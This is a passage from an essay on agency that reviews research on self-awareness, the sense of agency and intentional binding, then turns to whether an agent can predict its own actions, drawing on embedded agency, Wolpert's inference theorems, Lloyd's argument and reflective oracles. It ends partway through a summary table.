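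Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 situations. The person had eight possible actions and five possible outcomes in each situation. Empowerment and a score that rises with the ability to reach goals ranked the situations similarly but far from identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. The test favoured agreement because every outcome counted as a possible goal, so there were no useless switches.

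The measure based on goals is a better measure of power, but it depends on which goals are on the list. If the list contains only reading books from the prison library, the prisoner may be as powerful by this measure as anyone outside, but not if it also includes walking on the beach. The measure also doesn't show whether the person wants any of these things or chose their own goals. Like empowerment, it could rise or fall when the prison's rules change, even if the prisoner's capacity to choose and act stays the same.

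## Must an agent be aware of itself?

An agent with high empowerment can sense what follows from its actions, but it need not register that its own actions are the cause. The four-part definition does not require this or any other kind of self-awareness. Whether it should depends on what "self-awareness" means, since the word covers at least four abilities:

- **Telling one's own effects from outside events.** When we move our eyes, the image of the room sweeps across the retina, but we do not see the room move.
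- **Having a self-model.** A robot vacuum cleaner may mark its own position on its map of the room.
- **Having a sense of agency.** Someone who throws a ball usually feels that they are the one throwing it.
- **Reflecting on oneself.** A smoker may wonder whether they want to be a person who smokes.

### The fly in the striped cylinder

*Das Reafferenzprinzip* ("The Reafference Principle"; von Holst and Mittelstaedt, 1950) describes the classic experiment on telling one's own effects from outside events. A fly walked inside a cylinder painted with vertical black and white stripes. When the cylinder rotated, the fly turned with it, a reflex that keeps its view steady if something pushes it off course. The fly also turned without difficulty when the cylinder was stationary, which the reflex should have prevented. When the fly turns left, the stripes sweep to the right across its eyes, just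 as if the cylinder had rotated to the right, so the reflex should turn the fly back again.

One possible explanation was that the fly ignores what it sees while turning. To test this, von Holst and Mittelstaedt twisted the fly's head upside down, by 180 degrees, so that the fly saw the stripes move in the opposite direction. If the fly ignored its eyes during a turn, this should have made no difference. Instead, once the fly started to turn in either direction, it kept circling.

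They proposed that when the fly's nervous system sends a command to turn, it also sends a copy of that command, the *efference copy*, to the part that processes vision. The copy predicts how the image will move because of the turn. The fly subtracts the prediction from what it sees, and the reflex responds only to the difference. Suppose, for example, that the fly turns 30 degrees to the left:

| Situation | Predicted image movement | Actual image movement | Difference | Effect of the reflex |
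| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cylinder is still | 30° right | 30° right | None | None |
| The cylinder also rotates 10° to the right | 30° right | 40° right | 10° right | Turns the fly right |
| The cylinder is still, but the fly's head is upside down | 30° right | 30° left | 60° left | Turns the fly further left |

In the last case, the prediction has the wrong sign, so subtracting it makes the difference larger. The reflex then turns the fly further in the direction it was already going, which moves the image again, and the cycle repeats.

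This explanation is elegant, but the experiment does not prove it. Mittelstaedt himself pointed out a year later that the fly's behaviour did not require an efference copy, according to *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation* (Heisenberg and Wolf, 1979). The command to turn could be added to the reflex, and a strong enough command would turn the fly despite the reflex. With the head upside down, the reflex would push in the same direction as the command and keep the fly circling.

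Heisenberg and Wolf found better evidence in fruit flies. They glued each fly to an instrument that measured how hard it was trying to turn, and used a motor to move the scenery around it. Every so often, the fly suddenly tried to turn for about half a second. If the scenery moved as it would during a real turn, the fly did not react. If the scenery moved the opposite way, the fly reacted quickly and vigorously. If the command to turn were merely added to the reflex, the fly would have responded to both movements. Later recordings from the fly's brain fit this result. *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system* (Kim, Fenk and colleagues, 2016) describes signals related to the motor command that reach the visual cells behind the reflex and silence them during rapid turns.

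### Agents that cannot tell

The fly needs to distinguish its own effects from outside events because it has to respond to them differently. In other cases the same response works for both. Many jellyfish have small organs that detect tilt and help them right themselves. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, note that this sensing works without distinguishing a tilt caused by a wave from one caused by the animal's own swimming. They argue that early animals sensed the consequences of their own actions long before they evolved an internal signal to track those actions.

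*E. coli* is an even simpler example. When Macnab and Koshland moved the bacteria into a stronger solution, the bacteria could not tell that change from one caused by their own swimming. They can still find food because most rapid changes in concentration normally do come from their own swimming. If a bacterium is an agent, then an agent need not be able to tell whether it caused a change.

Jékely and colleagues credit simple animals with a "body-self", an organisation of sensors, movement and body shape that lets the animal sense and act as a single unit. The word "self" is a little misleading, because a body-self need not represent anything. It is closer to the individuality condition of Barandiaran and colleagues than to self-awareness.

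In more complex animals, the same signal may need different treatment depending on what the animal is doing. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes African fish that produce brief electric pulses both to communicate and to sense their surroundings. A fish's own pulse is noise when it is detecting its neighbours' pulses, but when it is locating objects by how they distort its electric field, its own pulse is the signal and its neighbours' pulses are noise. The fish has a separate sensory pathway for each task, and the internal signal that accompanies its own pulse affects the two pathways differently. Even this sophisticated way of tracking its own actions does not require the fish to think about itself.

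A self-model requires more than cancelling some of the agent's own effects, because the agent must represent itself. A vacuum cleaner that plans a route has to represent its own position as well as the furniture's, or it could not work out which way to go. Most agents that plan probably need at least this much. Such a self-model may be very sparse, like a dot on a map that contains nothing about how the machine makes decisions, and a complete one may be impossible for any agent. Under the four-part definition, a self-model is one more internal representation that only some agents need.

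### The comparator model

The *comparator model* extends the idea of the efference copy to explain the sense of agency. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, illustrate the model with someone turning on a light:

1. The person has a goal, which is for the light to be on.
2. An "inverse model" in the brain works backwards from the goal to a motor command that should achieve it, such as moving a hand to press the switch.
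3. The command goes to the muscles, and a copy of it goes to a "forward model".
4. The forward model predicts what the person will perceive as a result of the command, including the light coming on.
5. The brain compares this prediction with what the person actually perceives.
6. If the two match, the person feels that they turned on the light. If the room stays dark, or the light is an unexpected colour, this feeling is weaker.

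The forward model is a kind of self-model, because it represents how the person's own body will respond to a command. However, the first five steps require no experience. A robot arm could predict its position, compare the prediction with its sensors and correct the difference without feeling anything. It is also unclear why a match should produce a feeling. In the fly, a match leaves nothing for the reflex to respond to. If the comparison in the brain also gives zero when everything goes as predicted, something else has to produce the experience of being in control from that result.

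Schreiner and colleagues doubt that the prediction is needed. They suggest that people feel in control when they get the result they were aiming for, whether or not their motor command should have produced it. The intended result and the predicted one are usually the same, so the experimenters had to separate them. In each of two experiments, 16 people moved a pen quickly across a tablet to hit a target on a screen, without seeing their arm or the cursor. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but the colour was sometimes false. People then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they felt for the colour.

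Suppose a movement misses but the target turns green. An accurate forward model would have predicted red, so according to the comparator model the person should feel little responsibility. But people gave high ratings when the target turned green and lower ones when it turned red, and whether they had really hit it made little or no difference. The forward model may have been too imprecise to detect a near miss, but in the second experiment the pattern was the same for misses of up to 120 pixels, twice the width of the target. Schreiner and colleagues accept that people may like to take credit for success, which their design could not rule out. The results are still hard to reconcile with the view that the sense of agency depends mainly on motor predictions.

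### Correcting a movement without noticing

People can control a movement without being aware of how they are moving. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, asked 13 people to draw lines straight ahead of them on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed the line from a computer screen. On some trials, the computer made the line veer to the left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. Participants corrected for this by moving their hand the other way, so the line they saw was straight. But when asked which way their hand had gone, they grossly underestimated how far it had strayed, and nine of the 13 misjudged even the direction. They did no better in a second session, when they answered by drawing a line with their eyes closed.

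Later experiments have found that people overlook much larger deviations, though how large depends on the task. In *Motor equivalence in motor awareness* (Fasola, Betka and colleagues, 2026), people moved a cursor to a target, either with a joystick or by leaning with their whole body. They were equally likely to accept or reject the on-screen movement as their own at an average deviation of about 27 degrees for the hand and 22 degrees for the body. In *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories* (2014), people walking towards a target in virtual reality reached this point at about 15 degrees. They accepted 96% of undistorted trials as their own, but only 6% of those with a 30-degree deviation.

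"Without awareness" may be too strong, however. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021) had 31 people steer a cursor with a joystick, say whether the computer had deflected it, and rate their confidence. The deflections averaged about 20 degrees, and people noticed two thirds of them. When people wrongly said there had been no deflection, they were less confident the further the cursor had strayed, so some information about the error influenced their judgement even though they did not report it. They also detected more deflections than the cursor's largest error alone would have allowed, so they probably also used other information, perhaps from the movement of the hand.

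The people in all these experiments were plainly acting, because they had a goal and adjusted their movements to reach it. An agent therefore doesn't have to be aware of the details of what it does. But the participants knew roughly what they were doing, such as drawing a line or steering a cursor, so the experiments do not show that someone could act without knowing anything about it.

### The time between an action and its effect

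Researchers have looked for an indirect measure of the sense of agency, because asking people whether they caused something can be strange, especially when nobody else could have done it. The best known comes from *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002). Nine people watched a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds, and pressed a key whenever they chose. A tone followed 250 milliseconds later. They reported where the clock hand had been when they pressed the key or, in separate trials, when they heard the tone. The experimenters compared these reports with reports of key presses and tones that occurred alone.

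In another condition, a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement made the person's hand twitch, and the tone followed the twitch. In a third, the magnetic device only made a click. The last column below gives the interval that the average shifts imply:

| Event before the tone | Shift in the perceived time of the event | Shift in the perceived time of the tone | Implied interval (really 250 ms) |
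| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 189 ms |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 308 ms |
| Click, with no movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 249 ms |

A voluntary action and the tone that followed it thus seemed closer together than they were, an effect Haggard and colleagues called *intentional binding*. An involuntary twitch and the same tone seemed further apart. In a second experiment with 12 students, binding weakened as the delay between action and tone grew. With fixed delays, the tone seemed to come 97 milliseconds early after a delay of 250 milliseconds, but only 11 milliseconds early after 650.

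Many researchers have used binding to measure the sense of agency, but others argued that it reflects a belief that one event caused another, whoever or whatever was the cause. *To Bind or Not to Bind* describes work by Marc Buehner in which people judged events to occur earlier when they understood what caused them, even if the cause was mechanical. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019), people in virtual reality showed equally strong binding with and without an intentional action, as long as what they perceived was matched in time and space.

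*The sense of agency in near and far space* (Kong, Vernet and Farnè, 2026) provides similar evidence. It reanalyses an experiment in which a key press switched on a virtual light bulb. People either pressed the key themselves or had the experimenter push their finger down on it, and a cue made both kinds of press similarly predictable. The delay before the light came on seemed no shorter to people after a voluntary press than after a passive one. But it seemed shorter after either kind of press than when they only watched a bulb appear and then light up.

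The best evidence on the other side is *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 75 published studies. It found that both parts of the binding effect were stronger for more voluntary actions, but the shift in the perceived time of the outcome also depended on other factors, including the delay and whether the outcome was pleasant or unpleasant. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) found mixed results. Binding was about the same whether people acted with a human or a computer partner, which suggests that it depends on how predictable the outcome is. But in human pairs, people who reported more agency also showed more binding.

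Voluntary action probably contributes to binding, the perceived shortening of the interval between an action and its effect, but so do causation and predictability. This shortening is not enough to show that someone experiences an effect as their own, and its absence does not show that they did not cause the effect.

### When the feeling and the facts come apart

In 1999 Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested whether people can feel that they caused something when somebody else did. A participant and a second person, secretly working for the experimenters, rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor over a picture of many small objects, stopping about every 30 seconds. After each stop, the participant rated how much they had intended it. On some trials, the experimenters told the accomplice to stop on a particular object, such as a swan,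 and the participant heard "swan" through headphones. Participants rated these stops as more intentional if they heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than if they heard it 30 seconds before or one second after.

Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people infer they caused an event when a matching thought comes just before it and no other cause is obvious. Their theory bases the sense of agency on how people interpret events, while the comparator model bases it on signals inside the motor system. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* (2026) describes a third theory, cue integration, in which the sense of agency combines both kinds of information. This theory seems the most plausible, because a well-timed word can mislead people about what they caused, but they rarely feel that they caused a thunderstorm they were thinking about.

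The experiment does not support Wegner's later, broad claim that conscious will is an illusion. The participants did have their fingers on the board, so it was unclear how much they had contributed, and a feeling that is sometimes wrong in confusing situations may still be right most of the time. But the experiment is good evidence that feeling like the cause isn't enough to make someone the cause. Schreiner and colleagues cite a study in which typists made a similar mistake, taking credit for words that a computer had secretly corrected and accepting blame for errors it had inserted.

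Some neurological and psychiatric disorders have the opposite effect. In *anarchic hand*, which can follow damage to the middle of the frontal lobes, one of a person's hands reaches for nearby objects against their wishes. The person recognises the hand as their own but says that they are not the one moving it. They seem to be right, because although the hand's movements look purposeful, the person's intentions do not guide them and may conflict with them. If anything is acting here, it is a part of the person rather than the whole person.

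*Delusions of control*, which can occur in schizophrenia, are a better test of whether agency requires a sense of agency. People with these delusions feel that an outside force is producing their movements. The psychiatrist C. S. Mellor reported a patient who felt like a puppet while his own fingers picked up a pen. Unlike the movements of an anarchic hand, these movements may serve the person's goals. If the patient wanted the pen and would have adjusted his grip had it slipped, his own mental states were guiding the movement, as the standard theory of action requires, so picking up the pen was his action even though it didn't feel like it. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (2025) recounts that Frith's original comparator model was partly an attempt to explain such experiences. Roughly, the person moves normally, but something goes wrong in the comparison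 that would usually make the movement feel like theirs.

People with these disorders have a sense of agency for most of what they do, so the disorders show only that a *particular* action can lack it. We need cases such as bacteria and software to judge whether an agent could lack it altogether. Nothing suggests that a bacterium experiences its swimming as its own. If an agent must have a sense of agency, then bacteria, and probably many animals, are not agents, however well they control what they do.

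### Knowing what one is doing

The most important argument that agents must be aware of themselves comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention* (1957), she argued that someone who acts intentionally knows, without observation, what they are doing. A woman who rings a doorbell intentionally does not have to look at her finger to know that she is ringing it. If you ask her why she is ringing it and she replies, "I didn't know I was", then she was not ringing it intentionally.

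Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with the list made by a detective who follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical, but they have different functions. If both include butter but the basket contains margarine instead, the detective's mistake is in his list, while the shopper's is in what he did. For Anscombe, an agent's knowledge of their action is like the shopping list. It helps to make the action what it is, rather than reporting an action that would have been the same without it.

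This claim goes much deeper than the claim that actions come with a certain feeling. It also explains why delusions of control are so disturbing. A patient who has to watch his hand to learn what it is doing can only infer his own action from evidence, as an observer would.

Davidson objected with the example of a man who presses hard as he writes, in order to make ten carbon copies. The man doubts that the pressure will reach the tenth sheet. If it does, he has made ten copies intentionally, but while he was writing he knew only that he was trying to make them.

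One reply, which Michael Thompson developed, is that someone can be doing something without being certain to finish it. A woman can know that she is walking to the station even if she breaks her ankle on the way and never arrives. Similarly, if the man plans to check the copies and press harder when the last is blank, he is already making ten copies and knows it, even if his first attempt fails. This reply works well for actions that people can monitor and correct, but less well if the man has only one attempt and cannot check the result. We might then say that he is making ten copies only if the pressure is reaching the last sheet, and he doesn't know whether it is.

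A more modest reply is that the man knows what he is doing under *some* description. He knows that he is writing and pressing hard. Anscombe herself stressed that someone may know they are sawing a plank without knowing that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. I think this weaker claim survives the objection. It also fits the people who drew lines on the tablet, who knew they were drawing a line straight ahead but not that their hand was veering to one side.

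Even so, Anscombe's argument concerns people who can answer "Why are you doing that?" She allowed that other animals have intentions but denied that they can express them. A cat stalking a bird adjusts each step to what the bird does, and it would be strange to refuse to call the cat an agent until we found out what it knows about its own stalking. Anscombe's view is best understood as an account of intentional action in humans, which is a narrower subject than agency.

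Reflecting on oneself is more demanding still. Harry Frankfurt distinguished people who care which of their desires they act on from "wantons", who act on whichever desire is strongest. One drug addict may wish to be free of the craving, while another never thinks about it. Frankfurt used this contrast to explain what it is to be a person, and it may well matter for moral responsibility. But both addicts act when they take the drug. If reflection were necessary for agency, the second addict would not be an agent, and neither would most young children.

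### When influence is the agent's own

The four-part definition can therefore leave out the sense of agency and self-reflection. It may still need to include an agent's ability to tell its own effects from outside events, because the agent may need this ability to use its influence.

Suppose a mouse lives in a room with a lever and a light. The light comes on 80% of the time when the mouse presses the lever and 30% of the time when it doesn't, so pressing the lever raises the chance of light by 50 percentage points. To learn this, the mouse has to keep track of what happens both when it presses the lever and when it doesn't. If it counted only the times when the light followed a press, it would attribute every one of them to its own action. In another room, where the light comes on 80% of the time whatever the mouse does, it would keep pressing a lever that has no effect.

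To avoid this mistake, the mouse needs only some record of what it did, and behaviour that depends on the difference its actions make. This is close to what Kenton and colleagues test when they ask whether a system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The mouse does not need a feeling of control, a thought about itself, or even an efference copy that cancels its own effects at each moment, as the fly's does.

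If "influence" just means making a difference to the environment, the definition also doesn't require an agent to tell its own effects from other events, and *E. coli* and the thermostat both qualify. If the agent must be able to discover its own influence and adjust to it, then it does need some way of telling them apart. The thermostat has no way to do this, because it turns the heater off whether the heater has warmed the room or a lamp has warmed its metal strip.

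## Can an agent predict its own actions?

A mouse that has learned what a lever does knows what will happen if it presses the lever. To know what difference it will actually make, it would also have to know whether it will press it. An agent that fully understood its own influence would therefore have to predict its own actions, and four arguments conclude that no agent could always do so. They concern, respectively, the agent's size, its reaction to the prediction, questions about the predictor's own answers, and the time that prediction takes. An agent that avoids one of these obstacles can still face the others.

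### A self-model as large as the agent

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game that he can affect only through the controller and can hold entirely in his head. Emmy is an *embedded agent*, which means she is part of the world she reasons about and tries to change, and is smaller than it. The leading theories of rational choice mostly describe agents like Alexei, but every real agent is like Emmy.

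A complete model of Emmy's world would have to include Emmy in every detail, so her self-model would have to be as large as she is. Suppose a machine has ten bits of memory and uses four of them for its self-model. The ten bits can be in 1,024 states but the four bits can be in only 16, so each state of the self-model stands for 64 states of the machine on average. If some of those 64 lead to different actions, the self-model cannot predict which action the machine will take.

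Syrakos (2024) argues in *Free will and the paradox of predictability* that a computer cannot predict itself at twice the speed of events. If it could, one minute of calculation would give its state at two minutes. That state would include a prediction of its state at four minutes, which would include a prediction for eight minutes, and so on. One minute of calculation would therefore reveal the computer's entire future, which Syrakos thinks is impossible because a finite memory cannot hold infinite information and a finite calculation cannot produce it.

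The point about memory is mistaken because the future of an isolated, deterministic machine contains no more information than its present state and the rule that changes it. The point about calculation is better, but it fails when there is a shortcut. For example, one division gives the position of a clock's hands a billion hours from now.

Compression avoids the size argument in the same way. A machine with a million bits of memory, all of them zero, has a complete description one sentence long. Such states are rare, since fewer than one in a thousand possible states has a description more than ten bits shorter than the state itself. But real machines and animals are far from random, and a program can even contain a full description of its own code. A program that prints its own text, called a quine, contains a template and an instruction to print the template twice, once as code and once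 as quoted text.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent smaller than the world might know the true laws of physics and the world's starting state but still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. They call this *logical uncertainty*. Someone who knows how to multiply has the same kind of uncertainty about the product of two long numbers before working it out.

Predicting an action also requires much less than a complete self-model. People can know that they will have coffee tomorrow without knowing the state of a single neuron. The size argument therefore rules out a complete, uncompressed self-model, but it doesn't show that there is any action an agent could not foresee.

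### The contrary box

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle. He argued that such an intelligence could calculate the whole future if the world is deterministic. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even classical physics limits what a predictor inside the world can foresee. In 1965 Michael Scriven made a similar point about people who set out to defy predictions.

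*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) reduces the problem to a box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes red if someone enters the prediction "green", and green if they enter "red". Anyone could build such a box, and it is deterministic. Yet no prediction a forecaster enters will be correct, even if the forecaster knows the wiring, the laws of physics and everything that has ever happened.

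A forecaster who does not reveal the prediction can still be right. For example, someone who watches a colleague enter "green" knows that the box will flash red. In Scriven's version, nobody reveals the prediction, but the device has the same information as the forecaster, works out the prediction itself and does the opposite. This raises the question of which of them calculates faster. Ismael prefers the version in which the prediction is revealed, because speed then makes no difference.

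Donald MacKay applied a related idea to human choice in 1960. Suppose a brain scientist correctly predicts, from the state of a woman's brain, that she will choose tea. If she came to believe the prediction, her brain would change, and the prediction might no longer hold. MacKay concluded that she has no obligation to accept it before she chooses. But the prediction might well still hold, because a woman who likes tea will probably choose it whether or not anyone tells her she will.

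Syrakos replies that the paradox has no bearing on determinism. In his example, a row of dominoes is about to topple, and a heavy block can go in a near slot, where it props up the last domino, or a far slot, where it lets the domino fall. A forecaster must put the block in the near slot to signal "it will fall" or in the far slot to signal "it will stand". Without the talk of signals, the task is to make the domino fall while propping it up or make it stand without a prop, and nobody would expect either to be possible.

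The task is no easier for a computer that simulates the whole room, including itself. The simulation runs until the computer's own arm has to move the block. To continue, it needs the arm's choice of slot, but that choice depends on the simulation's result. If the computer assumes that the domino will fall, it calculates that the domino will stand, and when it corrects the assumption, it calculates that the domino will fall, so the corrections never end.

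Ismael gives another reason nobody inside the world could be Laplace's intelligence. To be sure what will happen here in one second, a forecaster would need to know about events up to 300,000 kilometres away, but no signal from that distance can arrive before the second is over. This limits prediction, but Syrakos is right that it does not explain the box, where even a forecaster with all the relevant information fails.

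Ismael's distinction between predicting the world from outside and predicting it from within explains this better. An outside observer, whose prediction is not an event in the world, could work out both what the forecaster will enter and what the box will flash. An inside forecaster's prediction is one of the world's events. The laws and starting conditions already fix what the forecaster enters and what the box does, so requiring them to match adds a further condition, and nothing guarantees that the world can meet it. Determinism therefore implies that the future is predictable from outside, but it does not imply that the future is predictable from within.

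A person can act like the box. Syrakos imagines predicting that he will go to the fridge in two minutes, then deliberately staying at his desk to watch videos. Someone determined to defy their own predictions cannot make a correct one. But a hungry person who predicts a trip to the fridge usually goes.

### Forecasts that come true when announced

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. They assumed that the result stays within fixed limits and that the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in what people do.

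Suppose a swimming club announces what share of its members, *p*, will come to the pool on Saturday. The members dislike crowds, so fewer come when the forecast is high. The share that actually comes is 0.9 − 0.5*p*. If the club forecasts that nobody will come, 90% come, and if it forecasts that everyone will, 40% come. The forecast is correct only if *p* = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.6, so the club can predict attendance correctly by announcing 60%.

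The club can also reach this figure by repeated correction, using each result as the next forecast:

| Forecast | Share that would come | Distance of the forecast from 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 45% | 30 points |
| 45% | 67.5% | 15 points |
| 67.5% | 56.25% | 7.5 points |
| 56.25% | 61.9% | 3.75 points |

The corrections swing back and forth, as they did with the dominoes, but here each swing is half as large as the last.

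A forecast that comes true is called a *fixed point* of the reaction. At a forecast of 0%, the share that comes cannot be lower than the forecast, and at 100% it cannot be higher. If the share is plotted against the forecast as a line without gaps, the line must therefore pass through a point where the two are equal. Without these limits, even a continuous reaction may have no fixed point. Syrakos gives the example of a quantity with no upper limit that always ends up one greater than the announced value.

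The box with two lights has no fixed point because it allows only two forecasts. If it instead accepted a probability *p* of green and flashed green with probability 1 − *p*, a forecast of 50% would be correct. But if it always flashed green when *p* was below 50% and red otherwise, the chance of green would jump from 100% to 0% at *p* = 50%, and every forecast would be wrong again.

To find a fixed point, a forecaster has to know how people will react to the forecast, and there may be more than one fixed point. If a trusted newspaper predicted that a bank's customers would withdraw their money, they might do so, and if it predicted that they would leave their money in the bank, they might do that. Either forecast would then come true, so the newspaper would in effect be choosing the outcome. People are often in the newspaper's position when they predict their own actions.

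### Wolpert's theorems

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), David Wolpert turned the idea of a self-defeating prediction into a general theorem. He starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. An *inference device* consists of two functions of the history. *X* gives the device's set-up, including the question it has to answer, and *Y* gives its answer, yes or no. The device can *infer* a quantity if, for every value the quantity could have, some set-up guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" The definition does not depend on how the device works or when it answers, so it covers prediction, observation and memory.

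Wolpert proves that for every device there is some yes-or-no quantity that it cannot infer. The simplest example is the device's own answer. To infer that, the device would need a set-up that guaranteed a correct answer to the question "Is your answer to this question 'no'?" But "yes" would be wrong because the device did not answer "no", and "no" would be wrong because it did.

Wolpert shows how to turn this into a question about the future. The laws of physics will turn all the states the world could be in at noon with a computer's screen showing "yes" into a certain set of states at one o'clock. Suppose the computer must answer at noon whether the world at one o'clock will be *outside* that set. If the screen shows "yes", the world will be inside the set, and if it shows "no", the world will be outside, provided that the laws never turn two different states into the same one. The computer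 is wrong either way, however long it has had to calculate and whatever information its programmers gave it. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that such limits hold even in a universe with finitely many states and for a device more powerful than any ordinary computer.

Another of Wolpert's theorems states that two devices cannot both infer each other if their set-ups are independent, meaning that any set-up of one is compatible with any set-up of the other. If they could, Alice could set her device to give the same answer as Bob's, while Bob set his to give the opposite answer to Alice's. The two answers would then have to be both the same and different. One device may still be able to predict the other. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, an earlier paper, similarly supposes that the universe has room for a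 second copy of a computer, and concludes that no computer can reliably predict every system faster than events unfold. This result is compatible with weather forecasting, because forecasts are not guaranteed to be correct and do not cover every system.

The theorems are very general, but they rule out less than they seem to. Wolpert also proves that for any quantity there is some device that can infer it, so the theorems do not identify an event that nobody could predict. The question a device must get wrong is one whose correct answer is always the opposite of the answer it gives. If a woman concludes at noon that she will catch the eight o'clock train, her conclusion and her catching the train are two different events, and the theorems do not prevent her from being right.

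### Is it quicker to predict a decision than to make it?

An accountant who needs an hour to work out which of two pensions is better may be unable to tell which one she will choose until she has done most of the sums, even if she isn't trying to defy a prediction. Lloyd (2013) argues in *A Turing test for free will* that this is true of decision-making in general. The argument applies to any "decider" whose decision-making a computer could simulate in principle, whether a person, a dog or a phone's operating system.

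Lloyd's first result is based on Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. It follows that no general method can tell, for every decider, whether it will reach a decision. This hardly affects ordinary choices, because the difficulty arises only when there is no time limit. Syrakos illustrates this with an immortal person who might one day say the word "abibliophobia". A good enough simulation could show whether they will say it in the next thousand years, but if they never say it, no simulation could run long enough to prove that.

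The second result applies to decisions with a deadline. Lloyd treats silence at the deadline as a "no", so a dog that has not decided to flee must fight. Suppose a forecasting program could tell, before the deadline, what any decider would decide about any problem. Now make a numbered list of all the deciders that meet the deadline, and number the problems too. The first few decisions might be these:

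| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Decider 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Decider 3 | No | Yes | **No** |
| Contrary decider | No | No | Yes |

The contrary decider uses the forecasting program to find out what decider 1 would do about problem 1, and does the opposite. It does the same for decider 2 and problem 2, and so on down the list. It therefore differs from every decider on the list about at least one problem. But the forecasting program meets the deadline, and reversing its answer takes almost no time, so the contrary decider should also be on the list. It would then have to differ from itself about at least one problem, which is a contradiction. The forecasting program therefore cannot exist, and any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciders do.

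Some decisions are easier to predict than to make. Lloyd describes regular lunches with his wife at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order. The proof shows that there is no shortcut for predicting some decisions, but it does not show whether these include any ordinary human decisions. Lloyd's remark that it is less efficient to simulate yourself than to be yourself is a good rule of thumb for a full simulation, but people can often predict their own actions from their habits.

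Ismael objects that Lloyd has the wrong explanation for why we cannot predict our own choices. Even if an agent could simulate its decision very quickly, it could look at the result and then do something else. This is true of an agent that wants to defy the prediction. The accountant would have no reason to defy a reliable prediction, since it would save her an hour, so her difficulty is the one Lloyd describes.

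### How an agent could predict itself consistently

Two agents that try to predict each other can get stuck. If each runs a copy of the other's program, each copy has to run another copy, and the calculation never ends. In rock-paper-scissors, mutual prediction also leads to a contradiction, because two players who could each predict the other's next move would both win. Game theory avoids this by letting the players choose at random. If each plays rock, paper and scissors with a probability of one third, each can know the other's strategy and still not do better by changing their own.

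In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano extended this solution to computer programs in general. In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A *reflective oracle* answers questions such as "Will this program output 1 with probability greater than 50%?" about programs that can consult the same oracle.

Suppose a contrary program asks the oracle that question about itself, then outputs 0 if the oracle answers "yes" and 1 if it answers "no". A definite "yes" would be false, because the program would then certainly output 0, and a definite "no" would be false too. The reflective oracle therefore answers "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, the borderline case in which the rules allow the oracle to give either answer. This is the same fixed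 point as in the box that accepts probabilities.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to design agents that predict their own actions. Their *embedded Bayesian agent* considers hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself, whereas an ordinary learning agent considers hypotheses about its environment. The embedded agent predicts both its next observation and its next action.

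Such an agent learns about itself from its own behaviour, much as an outside observer would. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses: that it cooperates with others 90% of the time, or that it does so 50% of the time. After it cooperates ten times in a row, Bayes' theorem gives the first hypothesis a probability of 99.7%, and the agent puts its probability of cooperating next time at about 90%.

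Meulemans and colleagues build on a theorem that these predictions converge to the truth if the agent initially gave the true universe a nonzero probability. This condition, called a *grain of truth*, is hard to meet when the universe contains other agents that are predicting the first agent. Reflective oracles make it possible to meet the condition. The agent can then start with hypotheses that cover every universe a computer could simulate, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions.

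Self-prediction can also change what an embedded agent does. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, two identical agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An embedded agent can treat its own cooperation as evidence that its twin will cooperate too, so it may cooperate where a standard agent would defect.

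This consistency requires much idealisation. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents based on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs. These assumptions remove the accountant's problem. No ordinary computer could run a reflective oracle exactly, and the agent's predictions become reliable only in the long run. In contrary cases, it can at best give a correct probability. The framework proves that a world can contain agents that predict themselves and one another without contradiction, but these agents are not fully embedded, because real embedded agents are limited by their size and speed.

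### What remains impossible

For agents with limited memory and time, each argument leaves a definite limit and a good deal of room around it:

| What no such agent can do | What it may still be able to do |
| --- | --- |
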